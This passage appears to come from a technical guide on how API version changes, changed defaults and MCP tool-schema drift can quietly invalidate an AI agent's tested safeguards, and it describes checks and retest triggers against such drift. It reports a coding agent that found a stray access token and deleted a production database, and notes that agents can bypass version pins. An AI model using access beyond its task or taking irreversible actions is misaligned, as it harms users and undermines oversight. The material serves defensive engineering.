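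Suppose she watches ten shops for six months, or 60 shop-months, and finds three relevant changes. She estimates 0.05 changes per shop per month, so she can wait about two months between tests and stay within the 5% limit. But with only three events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.15 changes per shop per month, and at the upper end she would have to test every three weeks.

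Finding no changes would also leave her uncertain. If she saw none in six months at ten shops, or 60 shop-months, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 3/60, or 0.05 changes per shop per month, so she still could not justify an interval longer than two months. These estimates assume that all the shops change at the same rate. If one shop produced all three changes, she should estimate its rate separately and test it more often.

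## Using API versions, deprecation notices and shutdown dates as retest triggers

Many API providers publish the dates of some changes months ahead, so the developer can schedule a test around each one instead of estimating how often those changes happen. But providers write these notices to keep customers' software working, and a safeguard can fail on a different day from the software around it.

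### How providers number and announce versions

A version number identifies one published set of endpoints, fields and behaviour. Larkfield puts it in the URL, as in `/v1/orders`, and so does the shop platform Shopify. The code-hosting service GitHub reads it from a request header, `X-GitHub-Api-Version`. The payments company Stripe also accepts a header, but a direct call without one uses a default stored in the customer's account, according to Stripe's *Versioning*.

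An account's default API version is easy to leave out of an evaluation record because it appears in neither the code nor the call. Stripe's *Upgrade your integration* recommends naming the version in code instead. Recent releases of Stripe's libraries send the API version that was current when Stripe published them, unless the developer overrides it, so a routine library update can also change the API version.

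Providers announce new versions in changelogs, documentation and emails. Shopify also flags outdated calls in the developer's dashboard and may notify an emergency contact about imminent breaking changes. Whoever is responsible for the safeguard should also receive those notifications, since an engineer who only keeps the calls working may not think to retest it.

Changelogs usually sort changes by whether old calls still work. Stripe's *Changelog* labels each entry as breaking or non-breaking, and classes support for a new payment method on invoices and subscriptions as non-breaking. GitHub's *API Versions* lists new operations and new optional parameters among its additive changes, which should break nothing. Larkfield's `place_at` field would be additive under that policy, although it lets the agent place an order without asking. The developer therefore has to check the non-breaking entries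 too for anything that gives the agent a new way to buy.

### The Deprecation and Sunset headers

A deprecated endpoint still works, but its use is discouraged. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025, RFC 9745) defines a response header for the date of deprecation. *The Sunset HTTP Header Field* (Wilde, 2019, RFC 8594) defines a header for the shutdown date, when an endpoint is likely to stop responding.

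Suppose the agent places an order through `POST /v1/orders` in July 2026 and Larkfield replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Deprecation: @1788220800
Sunset: Mon, 01 Mar 2027 00:00:00 GMT
Link: </docs/v2-migration>; rel="deprecation"; type="text/html"
```

The first line means that the call succeeded. The number after `Deprecation` is midnight UTC on 1 September 2026, counted in seconds from the start of 1970. `Sunset` uses an older date format, and `Link` points to documentation about the change. Software that reads these headers should accept both date formats in either header, because GitHub documents its `Deprecation` header as a written date instead of a number.

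Deprecation doesn't change how an endpoint behaves, but Dalal and Wilde warn developers not to assume that the behaviour will stay the same after the deprecation date. Wilde describes the shutdown date as a hint, which the owner may change or withdraw. After that date, a caller may get an error, a redirect to another address or no reply at all, and the header doesn't indicate which.

A redirect is the most dangerous of these for a safeguard. Suppose the agent sends a draft to `POST /v1/drafts` without `submit`. The safeguard's rule allows the request, but Larkfield redirects it to a version 2 endpoint where `submit` defaults to true. If the agent's software follows redirects automatically, the card is charged without the safeguard checking the second address. The operator should turn off automatic redirects for any call that can change something, or run the safeguard again on the new address.

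When the agent's software receives either header, it should save the header with the date and alert a person. That person reads the documentation, lists the rules and test cases that involve the endpoint, and finds its replacement. They then write rules for the replacement and schedule a test before the agent can use it. The agent shouldn't follow the migration link and switch endpoints by itself. Wilde advises checking that such information is authentic before acting on it, and even authentic instructions could lead the agent to an endpoint that the safeguard doesn't cover.

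An operator can easily miss the headers. They apply to the endpoint that returned them. A provider may decide that a notice on its API's home page covers the whole API, but an agent that never requests the home page won't receive it. An agent that works through an MCP server probably won't see the headers either, because the server makes the API call and may pass on only the result. The server's operator would then have to log them.

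### What happens to a call that names an expired version

Providers differ most in how they treat a caller who ignores every notice. Under Salesforce's *API End-of-Life Policy* and GitHub's policy, the call returns an error, while Shopify answers it using a newer version.

| Provider | Minimum lifetime of a version | Notice | Call that names an expired version | Call that names no version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
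| Stripe | No end date given | No notice period given | No expiry described | Uses the account default, or the library's version |
| Shopify | 12 months | End dates published in advance; versions overlap by at least 9 months | Shopify answers with the oldest version still accessible | Shopify advises always naming one |
| GitHub | 24 months after the next version | At least 24 months' overlap | Fails with `410 Gone` | Uses 2022-11-28, then the next oldest supported version |
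| Salesforce | 3 years from release | At least 1 year | Fails with `410 Gone` | – |

Stripe publishes no end date for its old API versions. In 2022, Stripe promised in *API upgrades* not to change a customer's version until the customer was ready. Under that promise, an agent's API version changes only when someone on the customer's side changes it, which they may do without realising, for example by updating a library.

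When an API version shuts down, the resulting errors protect the user, because a failed call can't buy anything. But monitoring software has to recognise more than one error code. Payroll provider Gusto's notice *v2025-06-15 Deprecation* gives 406 for an expired version, and Apex Hours' *Salesforce SOAP API Retirement* lists 500, 410 and 400 for three Salesforce interfaces.

When a Shopify API version expires, requests that name it get the behaviour of a newer version. Shopify calls this falling forward. Version 2025-10, for example, is accessible until 15:00 UTC on 16 October 2026. An agent that still names it after that gets the behaviour of 2026-01, and from 16 January 2027 the behaviour of 2026-04. If nobody updates the version in the agent's calls, the agent moves to a newer version every three months, with no error to alert anyone.

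Shopify includes the API version it used in a response header, `X-Shopify-API-Version`, so the agent's software can compare it with the version the software requested. But if the first call after a version is shut down is a purchase, the software can't compare them until after the purchase. It should make a harmless call first, such as looking up a product, and refuse to buy anything if the versions differ.

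GitHub will end support for API version 2022-11-28 on 10 March 2028. Calls that name that version will then fail, so their operators will see an error. Calls that name no version will switch to the next oldest supported one, and their operators may only notice that something behaves differently. Primer, another payments company, also gives unversioned calls its earliest supported version.

### How often providers give warning

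The four policies above come from large companies that depend on outside developers, and other providers may give less warning. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020) examined 2,224 machine-readable specifications of 1,368 web APIs from a public directory. For APIs with several versions, it compared each specification with the one before it and found 251 versions with breaking changes. For 219 of these (87.3%), the previous specification had marked nothing as deprecated.

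At most, the remaining 12.7% gave proper warning in their specifications, because Yasmin and colleagues counted a version as having given warning even if it deprecated something unrelated to the break. But providers may have announced some of these changes in a changelog or by email, which this comparison didn't cover. Also, 102 of the 133 APIs with breaking changes belonged to Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, so the results mostly reflect one company. *To deprecate or to simply drop operations?* by Di Lauro, Serbout and Pautasso (2022) addresses the same question with a much broader collection of 149,704 APIs from public GitHub repositories, which makes it a better source for a rate across providers.

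Smaller breaking changes came with less warning. Breaking changes affected a median of 5 operations when the previous version had deprecated nothing, compared with 10 when it had deprecated something. Even a small change can defeat a safeguard, since replacing the single endpoint that charges a card can remove all of the safeguard's protection for API purchases.

Among the 219 APIs that marked something as deprecated in any version, Yasmin and colleagues found only three that warned callers in API responses, and 214 never gave a removal date. At the time, the document defining the Sunset header was a year old and the Deprecation header was still a draft, so neither was an established standard for most of these providers. Use of the headers still seems rare. API Evangelist, a commentator who catalogues published API specifications, lists only six providers that declare the Sunset header. Some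 organisations require both headers, including the US Department of Veterans Affairs in its *Version deprecation* standard.

A missing header is therefore almost no evidence that an endpoint is safe from change. A new version is a more dependable trigger for retesting. The developer can check the provider's version list and changelog each week, even if the old version carries no warning.

### What pinning buys and where it ends

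Version pinning means fixing the release of an API or tool that an agent uses, so that the agent doesn't move to a new release automatically. If the provider keeps its promises, pinning lets the developer choose when most breaking changes reach her agent. She can test the safeguard against the new version while users stay on the old one, and switch only if recall is still acceptable. Shopify goes further than most providers and guarantees that a stable version won't change while it is supported.

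GitHub's guarantee is weaker because new endpoints and optional parameters continue to reach every supported version, as GitHub's *REST API version 2026-03-10 is now available* (2026) explains. A pinned agent can therefore gain a new way to act while its pin stays the same. This matters more for an agent than for an ordinary program, because the agent may choose the new option while the program keeps sending the calls its programmer wrote.

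In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) found that adding tools with overlapping descriptions caused most of the accuracy loss in Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. Changes to descriptions and field names did less harm. The study measured whether the model made the right call and did not test whether safeguards caught wrong ones. Still, a model that picks a different tool after new ones are added can pick one that no safeguard rule covers.

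GitHub reserves the right to make breaking changes to an existing API version to fix serious security or reliability problems, without notice if necessary. It may also withdraw little-used services outside the normal schedule. Its lists of breaking and additive changes don't mention a changed default for an existing field, so pinning a version gives no clear protection against such a silent change.

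A version pin also covers only the interface it names. Shopify leaves several interfaces unversioned, including Shop Pay Wallet and Liquid, the template language for its shop pages. Web pages have no version that a visiting agent can pin. Stripe has separate version settings for API calls and for webhooks, the messages it sends to a customer's server when something happens. If a safeguard relies on webhooks to check whether an order went through, the record needs both versions.

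Another company may control which API version an integration uses. *Support new version on Stripe Payment Intent* announces that Spreedly, which connects merchants to payment companies, will move its default Stripe integration to a newer version on 30 September 2026. According to Spreedly's *Update Stripe Payment Intent Version to Dahlia*, Stripe will then no longer create a refund record when a merchant cancels a payment or collects only part of it. A check that looks for that record to confirm a cancellation would stop working, even though the merchant had changed nothing.

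An agent that writes its own requests can bypass a version pin. Larkfield puts the version in the URL, so an agent that finds `POST /v2/checkout` in the documentation can call it. The operator should enforce the version outside the model, in software that checks every request and rejects those for any other version.

Pinning an API version postpones changes but lets them accumulate. Salesforce plans to retire API versions 31.0 to 40.0 in summer 2028. An agent that stays on 31.0 until then has to jump at least ten versions at once. If the safeguard then fails its tests, the developer can't return to the old version while she repairs the safeguard. She should treat the shutdown date as the deadline for passing the tests.

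### From signal to action

The developer can decide in advance what each signal requires. In the table below, affected cases are the purchases that use the changed part and the harmless actions most similar to them. Including both lets her check for misses and false alarms. A full retest repeats all 500 cases. Suspension removes the agent's access to the tool, or at least to its irreversible actions.

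| Signal | Action |
|---|---|
| New version appears; the agent stays on the old one, which the provider doesn't alter | No retest; note the old version's end date |
| New response field that neither the agent nor the safeguard reads | No retest |
| New optional field on a call that can buy, delete or send | Retest affected cases |
| New endpoint or tool that can do any of these | Block it, then retest affected cases before allowing it |
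| Deprecation notice or header | Retest affected cases on the replacement before the agent uses it |
| Deprecation date passes while the agent still uses the endpoint | Retest affected cases, and shorten the retest interval |
| Someone changes the pin, the library or the account default, or an intermediary changes its version | Full retest, before the switch if possible |
| Provider makes an emergency breaking change to the pinned version | Suspend, then full retest |
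| Response comes from a different version than the agent requested | Suspend, then full retest |
| Call fails because its version has expired | Suspend until the replacement passes a full retest |
| Shutdown date arrives before the replacement has passed | Suspend on that date |

Suspending a tool is useful even when its calls already fail, because it stops an engineer from repairing the calls before anyone has checked the rules.

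To use the table, the developer needs to know which endpoints can buy, delete or send. If a changelog entry is too vague to tell, she should choose the stricter action. How the row for a passed deprecation date applies depends on the provider. Gusto gives version 2025-06-15 twelve months between deprecation and retirement, and in the last six it makes only critical fixes, decided case by case. An old test may be more likely to stay valid during those six months than before them, so quarterly tests could be enough in that period.

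### One migration, from notice to shutdown

Suppose Larkfield replaces version 1 on the dates in the example response, and the developer follows its changelog from the start.

| Date | Larkfield | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | Runs version 1 only | Tests the four rules; recall is 100% |
| 1 June 2026 | Announces version 2 and all later dates | Blocks `POST /v2/checkout` for the agent and writes a rule for it |
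| 1 July 2026 | Opens `POST /v2/checkout` and adds both headers to version 1 responses | Retests affected cases on the new endpoint |
| 1 September 2026 | Deprecates version 1 | Tests version 1 monthly instead of quarterly |
| 16 November 2026 | – | Runs a full retest, then moves the agent to version 2 |
| 1 March 2027 | Plans to shut down version 1 | Sends version 1 a harmless request and records the reply |

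The most important date for the safeguard is 1 July. Every old call still works that day, but the March result would be void if the developer hadn't blocked the new endpoint. A developer who reacted only on the deprecation date would leave the new endpoint uncovered for 62 days, and one who waited for the shutdown would leave it uncovered for 243 days. The headers that appear on 1 July give the dates for the old endpoint, although the risk comes from the new one.

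The full retest on 16 November also falls before the March record expires on 3 December. If recall drops, there are fifteen weeks to repair the safeguard while version 1 is still available to users.

The developer shouldn't delete the old rules just because 1 March has arrived, since providers often miss their own dates. Natterbox's *Salesforce Platform API Versions 21.0 through 30.0 Retirement* relayed a plan to retire those versions in summer 2023, but Salesforce didn't retire them until summer 2025. GitHub's *To infinity and beyond* (November 2022) promised a version with breaking changes within the next few months, and GitHub released it in March 2026. If Larkfield is late too, `POST /v1/orders` will still charge cards after 1 March. The developer should keep the rule for that endpoint until the shop refuses the call, and then keep version 1 blocked for the agent in case Larkfield restores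 it.

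## Finding changed defaults and meanings behind calls that still work

Larkfield announced every step of that migration in advance, but it may well change the default for `submit` without announcing it. The developer could then find the change only by checking what the calls do.

### How the same call comes to do something else

GitHub's own MCP server changed the default visibility of new repositories between versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0. Kim and Kang ran unmodified releases of both versions and called `create_repository` with only a name, leaving out the optional field `private`. Version 1.3.0 requested a public repository and version 1.4.0 a private one. Kim and Kang recorded the requests locally, so they created no real repositories. The documentation that GitHub (2026) published with 1.4.0 in June states the new default.

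Suppose a user asks an agent for a private repository called `project-x`.

1. The server sends its list of tools. The description of `private` gives the default as true.
2. The model reads this, concludes that it can leave the field out, and writes a call that contains only the name.
3. The safeguard checks the call, or a person approves it. Under the published default, the call is harmless.
4. The host sends the call to a running copy of the server, which may not be the copy that sent the list.
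5. That copy finds no value for `private` and fills in its own default.

If the copy in the last step runs version 1.3.0, the user's code becomes public, even though the call was valid throughout and the model, the safeguard and the person all made the right decision given the information available to them. Making the repository private again doesn't remove copies that strangers have already downloaded.

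Ordinary maintenance can cause an older release to handle a call written for a newer one. Operators roll back faulty releases and often run two releases side by side during an update. Kim and Kang put two copies of each release behind a load balancer that assigned calls to copies at random. Every call written from the 1.4.0 description that reached a 1.3.0 copy requested a public repository. The mismatch disappeared when they kept each agent on one copy.

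MCP's July 2026 revision may make such mismatches more common, because it removed the sessions that could tie an agent to one copy. GitHub (2026) presents the removal as a benefit because it makes a server easier to scale. Operators can still keep an agent on one copy, but they have to arrange it outside the protocol.

The same problem can invalidate an evaluation. Suppose a tester writes a rule that requires the user's approval before an agent makes a repository public, and tests it on 1.4.0. The rule applies when `private` is false and correctly allows calls that omit the field, because 1.4.0 makes those repositories private by default. For a user still running 1.3.0, each of those calls creates a public repository without approval. A rule written for 1.3.0 would also have to stop calls that omit the field, and after an upgrade all of those stops would be false alarms.

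### Changes that the description doesn't reveal

Kim and Kang reproduced three more cases with unmodified releases of other MCP servers: the Azure server, which manages resources in Microsoft's cloud; the Git server, a reference example from the MCP project; and DBHub, the database server whose read-only mode allowed writes.

| Server and call | Older release | Newer release | Did the tool's description change? |
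|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: create a repository, `private` omitted | Public | Private | Yes |
| Azure: create a data store, network option omitted | Open to public networks | Closed to public networks | Yes |
| Git: compare versions, with an argument that Git reads as an option | Writes a file | Rejects the call | No |
| DBHub: change a database setting in read-only mode | Changes it | Rejects the call | No |

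A developer who keeps digests of tool descriptions would notice the first two changes but miss the last two. The relevant description is the same in DBHub 0.22.2 and 0.22.6, so having a model reread it before every call wouldn't show whether read-only mode works. To check this, the developer needs the release number or a test that tries to write.

Setting a field explicitly doesn't always help either. It does on GitHub's server, where a call with `private` set to true requests a private repository under both releases. But the Azure option first appeared in release 2.0.0-beta.32. The previous release ignores it and always requests public access, even when a call explicitly turns that access off.

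In all four cases the newer release is safer, so the danger is greatest for users who haven't upgraded or whose operator has rolled back to an older release. A test on the latest release overstates how well these users are protected. Larkfield's new default makes an old call more dangerous, but Kim and Kang report no real release that did this. Such releases may just be harder to find, since maintainers usually explain security fixes in public and have less reason to publicise a default that became riskier.

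A tool's meaning can also change when it gains functions. In October 2025, GitHub merged several pull-request tools into fewer, more powerful ones, both in the copy that users install and in the one GitHub hosts (GitHub, 2025). In version 1.4.0, `pull_request_review_write` creates, submits or deletes a review depending on its `method` field. A rule that matches only the tool's name treats all three actions alike.

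Sometimes the program behaves the same and only the context changes. Kim and Kang had a model request the list of tasks, passing no arguments, in an empty session of the agent system OpenClaw. After a reconnection, the same call reached a different session and returned that session's task in all three runs. Listing a task does little damage, but a call to delete every task would presumably have reached the wrong session too.

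### Changes while a person is deciding

A tool can change while an agent waits for a person to confirm a call. Kim and Kang tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an invented tool that had two recipients, one safe and one protected. The first version of the tool defaulted to the safe recipient if a call named none. The model read that version's description and wrote a call with no arguments.

While the call waited for permission, the experimenters switched to a second version of the tool, whose default was the protected recipient, and the server notified the host that its tools had changed. The host left the waiting call unchanged. In all 12 such trials, across four ways of making the update, the call went to the protected recipient. In six control trials, where the tool stayed the same or changed compatibly, the call went to the safe recipient. In two further controls with strict checking,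 the call stopped without any effect.

The experiment shows that the failure can get past a commercial model and a real permission system. It doesn't show how often the failure happens, because the experimenters chose when the update occurred and built the tool to make the change matter. The risk probably grows with the wait for approval, so a payment that waits overnight for a manager's approval is more exposed than a click the user confirms in seconds.

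The host can save the server's release and a digest of the tool's description with each waiting call, then compare them with the current ones just before sending the call. If either has changed, the host discards the call and the model writes a new one for approval. This check fails when the server doesn't reveal its release, as at Larkfield, or when different copies of the server run different releases. It also adds approval requests, most of them caused by updates that changed nothing important.

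### Tying a call to the release it was written for

Kim and Kang propose a more selective remedy called formation-consistent dispatch. The host keeps the description the model read and attaches a signed credential to the call that identifies the release behind that description. The model never handles the credential. A gateway between the host and the server checks the credential and sends the call to that release. Immediately before the action takes effect, a final check confirms that the program and its configuration are the ones the gateway selected.

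An operator may retire a release while a call is still waiting, so the host can name one successor release when the model writes the call. A release qualifies only if the user allowed everything the call could do there. Suppose the call contains only the name `project-x`, and the user allowed only a private repository with that name. Version 1.3.0 can't be the successor because it would make the repository public, unless the call also sets `private` to true.

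The condition has two parts:

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on its left is included on its right. Software checks the second part, predicting the effects from the server's source code with a profile that a person has written and reviewed for that tool. The first part, that the prediction includes every effect it is meant to cover, depends on the reviewer's judgement.

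To compare this with simpler policies, Kim and Kang prepared two calls under version 1.4.0, one with `private` set to true and one without the field. Before the calls ran, they retired 1.4.0 and offered 1.3.0 in its place. They repeated each test three times.

| Policy | Calls with `private` set to true | Calls without the field | New approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original release | 0 of 3 completed | 0 of 3 completed | 6 |
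| Refuse the other release for every call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 |
| Accept the other release for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3, all public | 0 |
| Decide for each call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 |

Strict pinning, in the first row, was just as safe as the new method. It stopped all six calls because the release they needed no longer existed. The new method completed the three safe calls and blocked the three unsafe ones, which saved three approvals. The comparison shows that the mechanism works as designed, but it used only two distinct calls and a known difference between the releases, so it is weak evidence of how many approvals a real deployment would save.

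Writing profiles takes expert work, so their value depends on how long they last. Kim and Kang's four profiles handled 29 of 32 releases without edits. The other three were DBHub releases in which the maintainers had reorganised the code, and the software referred them to a person. Kim and Kang chose releases around known changes in behaviour, so this result isn't a success rate for updates in general. In a setup spread over three virtual machines, the method added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call. With 32 requests at a time, throughput fell to 63% of the unprotected level.

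The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the surrounding system:

- The host keeps the record of each call unaltered.
- Every call goes through the gateway, which has an accurate list of releases and a trustworthy clock.
- The operator has declared everything that can change what a call does, including settings, feature flags and other services behind the server.
- The profile's author and reviewer have understood the code correctly.
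- No route to the effect avoids the final check.

The method works even if an attacker controls the system that routes calls and rolls out releases, provided the attacker can't forge credentials.

A developer can meet these conditions for an MCP server that she runs from published source code, but not for Larkfield, because she has neither its source code nor a way to install a check that runs before the card is charged. Even a server she runs may only pass requests on to another service. The profile for GitHub's tool covers the code up to the request that the server sends to GitHub, and what GitHub then does with that request is an assumption outside the profile.

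### How often MCP servers change what they advertise

Four servers are too few to show how common silent changes are. The closest thing to a wider count is *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan's census of the MCP registry. For the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version by August 2026, it compares each version's server description, software packages and remote addresses with those of the previous version. Of these servers, 51.1% changed at least one of the three between versions, 40.6% changed silently, and 4.2% moved a remote address to a different host.

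In the census, a change is silent if the identifiers stay the same while the description or destination changes, whether or not old calls still do the same thing. About nine in ten of the servers in the 40.6% had a rewritten description.

A move to another host deserves more attention because the agent's calls, and any credentials they carry, now go to a different machine under the same name. MCP doesn't notify clients that have already installed the server. Kraishan expects most of these moves to be routine and doesn't claim that any was malicious. But neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, so the client should ask for the user's approval again when the host changes.

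The registry doesn't version tool definitions, so the share of servers whose old calls now do something else could be higher or lower than 40.6%.

Among servers that changed at all, half first changed on the day they were first published, and three-quarters within a week. A developer who adopts a brand-new server could therefore wait a week before running an expensive evaluation, and keep the agent off the server until then. But the registry's records covered only eleven months, so changes that take longer to appear are probably underrepresented.

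Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security warning from Kraishan's code scanner. But when Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's findings by hand, 44% were false. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the amount of code, and larger servers had more warnings. This evidence is too weak to condemn any particular server, but checking for silent changes is an easy way to decide which servers to test first.

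### When a default decides whether a deletion is final

Defaults can also determine how much a deletion destroys and whether anyone can undo it. In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, some objects own others. For example, a ReplicaSet keeps a set number of copies of a program running and owns those copies. According to Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*, deleting an owner also deletes the objects it owns unless the caller chooses otherwise.

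The default used to be the opposite for many types of owner. Unofficial Kubernetes, a copy of older documentation, lists ReplicaSets among the owners whose dependents stayed in place by default, and a later copy of *Garbage Collection* dates that default to before version 1.9. A safeguard might once have allowed an agent to delete a ReplicaSet because the program would keep running, but under the current default the program stops. A caller can avoid relying on either default by setting the `propagationPolicy` field, and Kubernetes' *Use Cascading Deletion in a Cluster* explains how to choose the type of deletion.

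Other changes have made deletion safer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides software for car-rental businesses. The agent was reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6 and working on a task in a separate test environment. Railway, which hosted the database, gives its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call `volumeDelete`. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it, whereas Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action.

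Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a post from the customer's side confirming that Railway recovered the data. The call did what it had always done, so drift didn't cause the deletion. But deletion had different defaults in the dashboard and the API, so a tester who tried it in the dashboard and recorded it as reversible would have been wrong about the API. GitHub's defaults also differed between interfaces. Its website began to preselect "Private" for people who signed in through their organisation (*Default visibility for new repositories*, 2020), but version 1.3.0 of its MCP server still defaulted to public six years later.

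After the incident, Railway changed the existing API so that all deletions wait 48 hours. Railway described this safer behavior publicly, but the change is still silent because old `volumeDelete` calls work without deleting the volume right away. Roboflow, a computer-vision platform, has made a similar change. Its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* explains that removed items, including those removed through its API, now go to a trash folder for 30 days.

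Even a safer default can make an old evaluation wrong. At Roboflow, the irreversible step is now emptying the trash, so a rule that covers only the original delete call would miss it. The same rule may cause more false alarms, because it still interrupts deletions that the user could easily reverse. A waiting period protects only users who notice the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a Railway database on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, the 48-hour waiting period will have ended.

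Before recording a deletion as reversible, the developer should delete something disposable, restore it and check what came back. Restoring a Roboflow project, for instance, may not bring back an unfinished training run, because deleting the project cancels any training in progress. She should repeat the test on each interface the agent can use.

### Sending consequential fields and testing omitted ones

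For every call that can buy, delete, send or publish something, the developer should list the fields that determine the outcome. These include `submit` at Larkfield, and `private` and `propagationPolicy` at the other services above. The agent's software should require a value for each of these fields before the safeguard checks the call. If the model leaves one out, the software can add the value that the user's instructions permit or return the call to the model. Every Larkfield draft would then be sent with `submit` set to false, so the shop's new default would never apply.

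Instructing the model to include these fields is less dependable than enforcing them in software. When Kim and Kang tried such instructions, the model's calls contained safe values, but nine of the 16 completed calls went to a different release from the one whose description the model had read. They also tried having the model reread the schema, but in eight trials this never led the software to request a new list of tools from the server.

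Setting a field explicitly protects against a changed default only while the service reads the field and keeps its meaning. It wouldn't have helped with the older Azure release, which ignored the network option, or with DBHub, where the fault was in the read-only mode. The developer also can't set a field she doesn't know about, such as Larkfield's new `place_at`, so she still has to watch for additions to the schema.

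Once every call includes `submit`, normal use no longer reveals whether the default has changed. That still matters if another program, or the agent writing its own request, leaves the field out. The developer should therefore test the field in three ways, on an account or a copy of the shop where an order has no real cost:

| Test call | Effect in March | What a different effect now suggests |
|---|---|---|
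| `submit` omitted | Saves a draft | The default has changed; find everything that omits the field |
| `submit` set to false | Saves a draft | The shop ignores the field or has changed its meaning; suspend the tool |
| `submit` set to true | Places an order | Purchases may now go through another field or endpoint; find it and retest |

She should check the list of orders and the card's charges to see what the call did, since the reply may look the same in every case. A failed call needs a separate investigation, because the cause could be unrelated, such as an expired token.

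One call per row may not be enough if the service runs several copies. If a share *q* of the copies behaves differently and each call reaches a copy at random, the chance that *n* calls all miss the difference is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With two old copies out of four, as in Kim and Kang's setup, a single call misses the old release half the time, and five calls miss it about 3% of the time. With one old copy in ten, the developer needs 29 calls to have a 95% chance of finding it. If she runs the server herself, she can test each copy directly.

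## Detecting drift with schema comparison, contract tests and scheduled probes

Somebody has to make the three test calls for `submit` to detect a changed default, and the calls cover only one field at one shop. Software can repeat such checks every day across many fields, pages and services. Engineers already have several methods for this, but most are designed to keep programs working, so the developer has to adapt them to protect a safeguard.

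### Comparing schemas between releases

The developer saves the schema on the day of the evaluation, fetches the current one whenever a new release appears, and runs a program that lists the differences and sorts them by type. If she saved nothing, she can often recover the old schema of a packaged MCP server by installing the old release and requesting its list of tools. *SchemaCaps* tried this with 657 releases, and 604 responded. Larkfield's API runs only on the shop's own machines, so she can't install an old copy.

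The program's rules determine which differences she sees. Optic's *Detect Breaking Changes* describes rules that fail a software build if an existing endpoint gains a required parameter or an optional parameter becomes required. Larkfield's `place_at` is optional and `POST /v2/checkout` is a new endpoint, so neither breaks an old call, and rules like these would pass both. The pkg.go.dev documentation for another program, oasdiff, lists checks for defaults that a new specification adds, changes or removes. Such a check would catch the new default for `submit` if Larkfield publishes it.

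A service can also change while its specification stays the same. *Differential Regression Testing for REST APIs* describes sending the same sequences of requests to different versions of a service and comparing the replies. Across 17 versions of Azure's networking APIs, this revealed 5 faults in the specifications and 9 in the services. Comparing only the specifications would presumably have missed the 9 service faults.

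### Compatible changes that widen what an agent may do

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` field, which names the program that interprets the command and accepts any string. Old calls still work, but the agent can now choose the shell. If a developer tested a rule for blocking dangerous commands in only one shell, the rule may not block equivalent commands in another.

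*SchemaCaps* proposes a rule for finding such changes. For each argument, it considers the effective value, which is the value in the call or, if the call leaves the argument out, the published default. If there is no published default, the effective value is a marker meaning that the server decides. The host keeps the user's approval after an update only if

effective values after ⊆ effective values before

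for the arguments that carry authority. An argument carries authority if its value can change the target of the action, the destination of data, the account involved or the way the action runs. `shell` does, while a limit on the number of search results doesn't. A person can mark arguments as harmless, and the rule treats all the others as carrying authority, so a server gains nothing by giving a dangerous field an innocent name.

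In practice, the host suspends the tool and asks the user to approve it again if an update:

- adds a field to a tool that used to reject unknown fields;
- makes the tool accept unknown fields, empty (`null`) values or a wider range of values;
- makes a required field optional;
- changes a published default;
- removes a field that was required or had a default.

The host also asks for approval when the server's identity changes, when the server stops describing a tool as read-only, or when the software can't tell whether the update gives the agent new abilities. It doesn't ask when an optional field without a default becomes required, because that change may break old calls but doesn't let the agent do anything new.

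Removed fields are easy to overlook. In a test with 600 generated schema changes, an earlier version of the rule let through 27 of the 330 that widened the agent's authority. In 24 of those 27, the update had removed a required field or one with a default, which left the value up to the server. For example, if Larkfield deleted `submit` from its schema, the shop alone would decide whether a draft became an order.

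The team ran a pilot on 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. It found 1,197 changes to a tool's input schema between consecutive sampled releases. In 580 of them, every old call stayed valid, but 412 of these widened at least one argument or allowed undeclared fields. After labelling a selection by hand, the team counted at least 76 compatible changes that added or widened an argument that carries authority.

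Only one of the 580 changed a published default. The pilot doesn't show whether defaults rarely change or servers rarely publish them. Either way, schema comparison is unlikely to reveal many changed defaults.

The table compares the rule with two simpler policies. Schema pinning requires a new approval after any change to the input schema, while a compatibility check requires one only if old calls might fail.

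| Policy | New approvals for existing tools | Compatible widenings accepted without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Schema pinning | 1,197 | 0 |
| Compatibility check | 617 | 412 |
| *SchemaCaps* rule | 645 | 0 |

The last two totals are close, but the policies require approval for different changes. The rule accepted 323 incompatible changes without approval and required approval for all 412 compatible widenings, which the compatibility check accepted. Every policy also requires approval for the 907 tools that servers added during the pilot. With those included, the rule requires 1,552 approvals and schema pinning requires 2,104, so the rule reduces approvals by 26% instead of 46%.

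The pilot shows that such widenings exist and what the downsides of each policy are, but it doesn't show how common widenings are, because the team chose official and heavily downloaded servers and a few of them dominated the results. For example, one server for automating mobile phones added two file-path arguments to 37 tools. Nobody has measured how many of the 645 questions users would consider unnecessary.

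The developer can use the same rule to decide when to retest, but it can miss a change that matters at Larkfield. JSON Schema, the format in which MCP tools describe their inputs, accepts unknown fields unless the author forbids them. If the old draft schema accepted them, the agent could always have sent `place_at`, so the rule accepts the update. But the shop ignored that field before the update, and now the field makes it place an order. She should therefore retest whenever a call that can buy gains a new field, even if the rule accepts the update. The rule also can't detect new behaviour behind an unchanged schema, as in DBHub's read-only mode. When the team staged such a change, none of the policies detected it.

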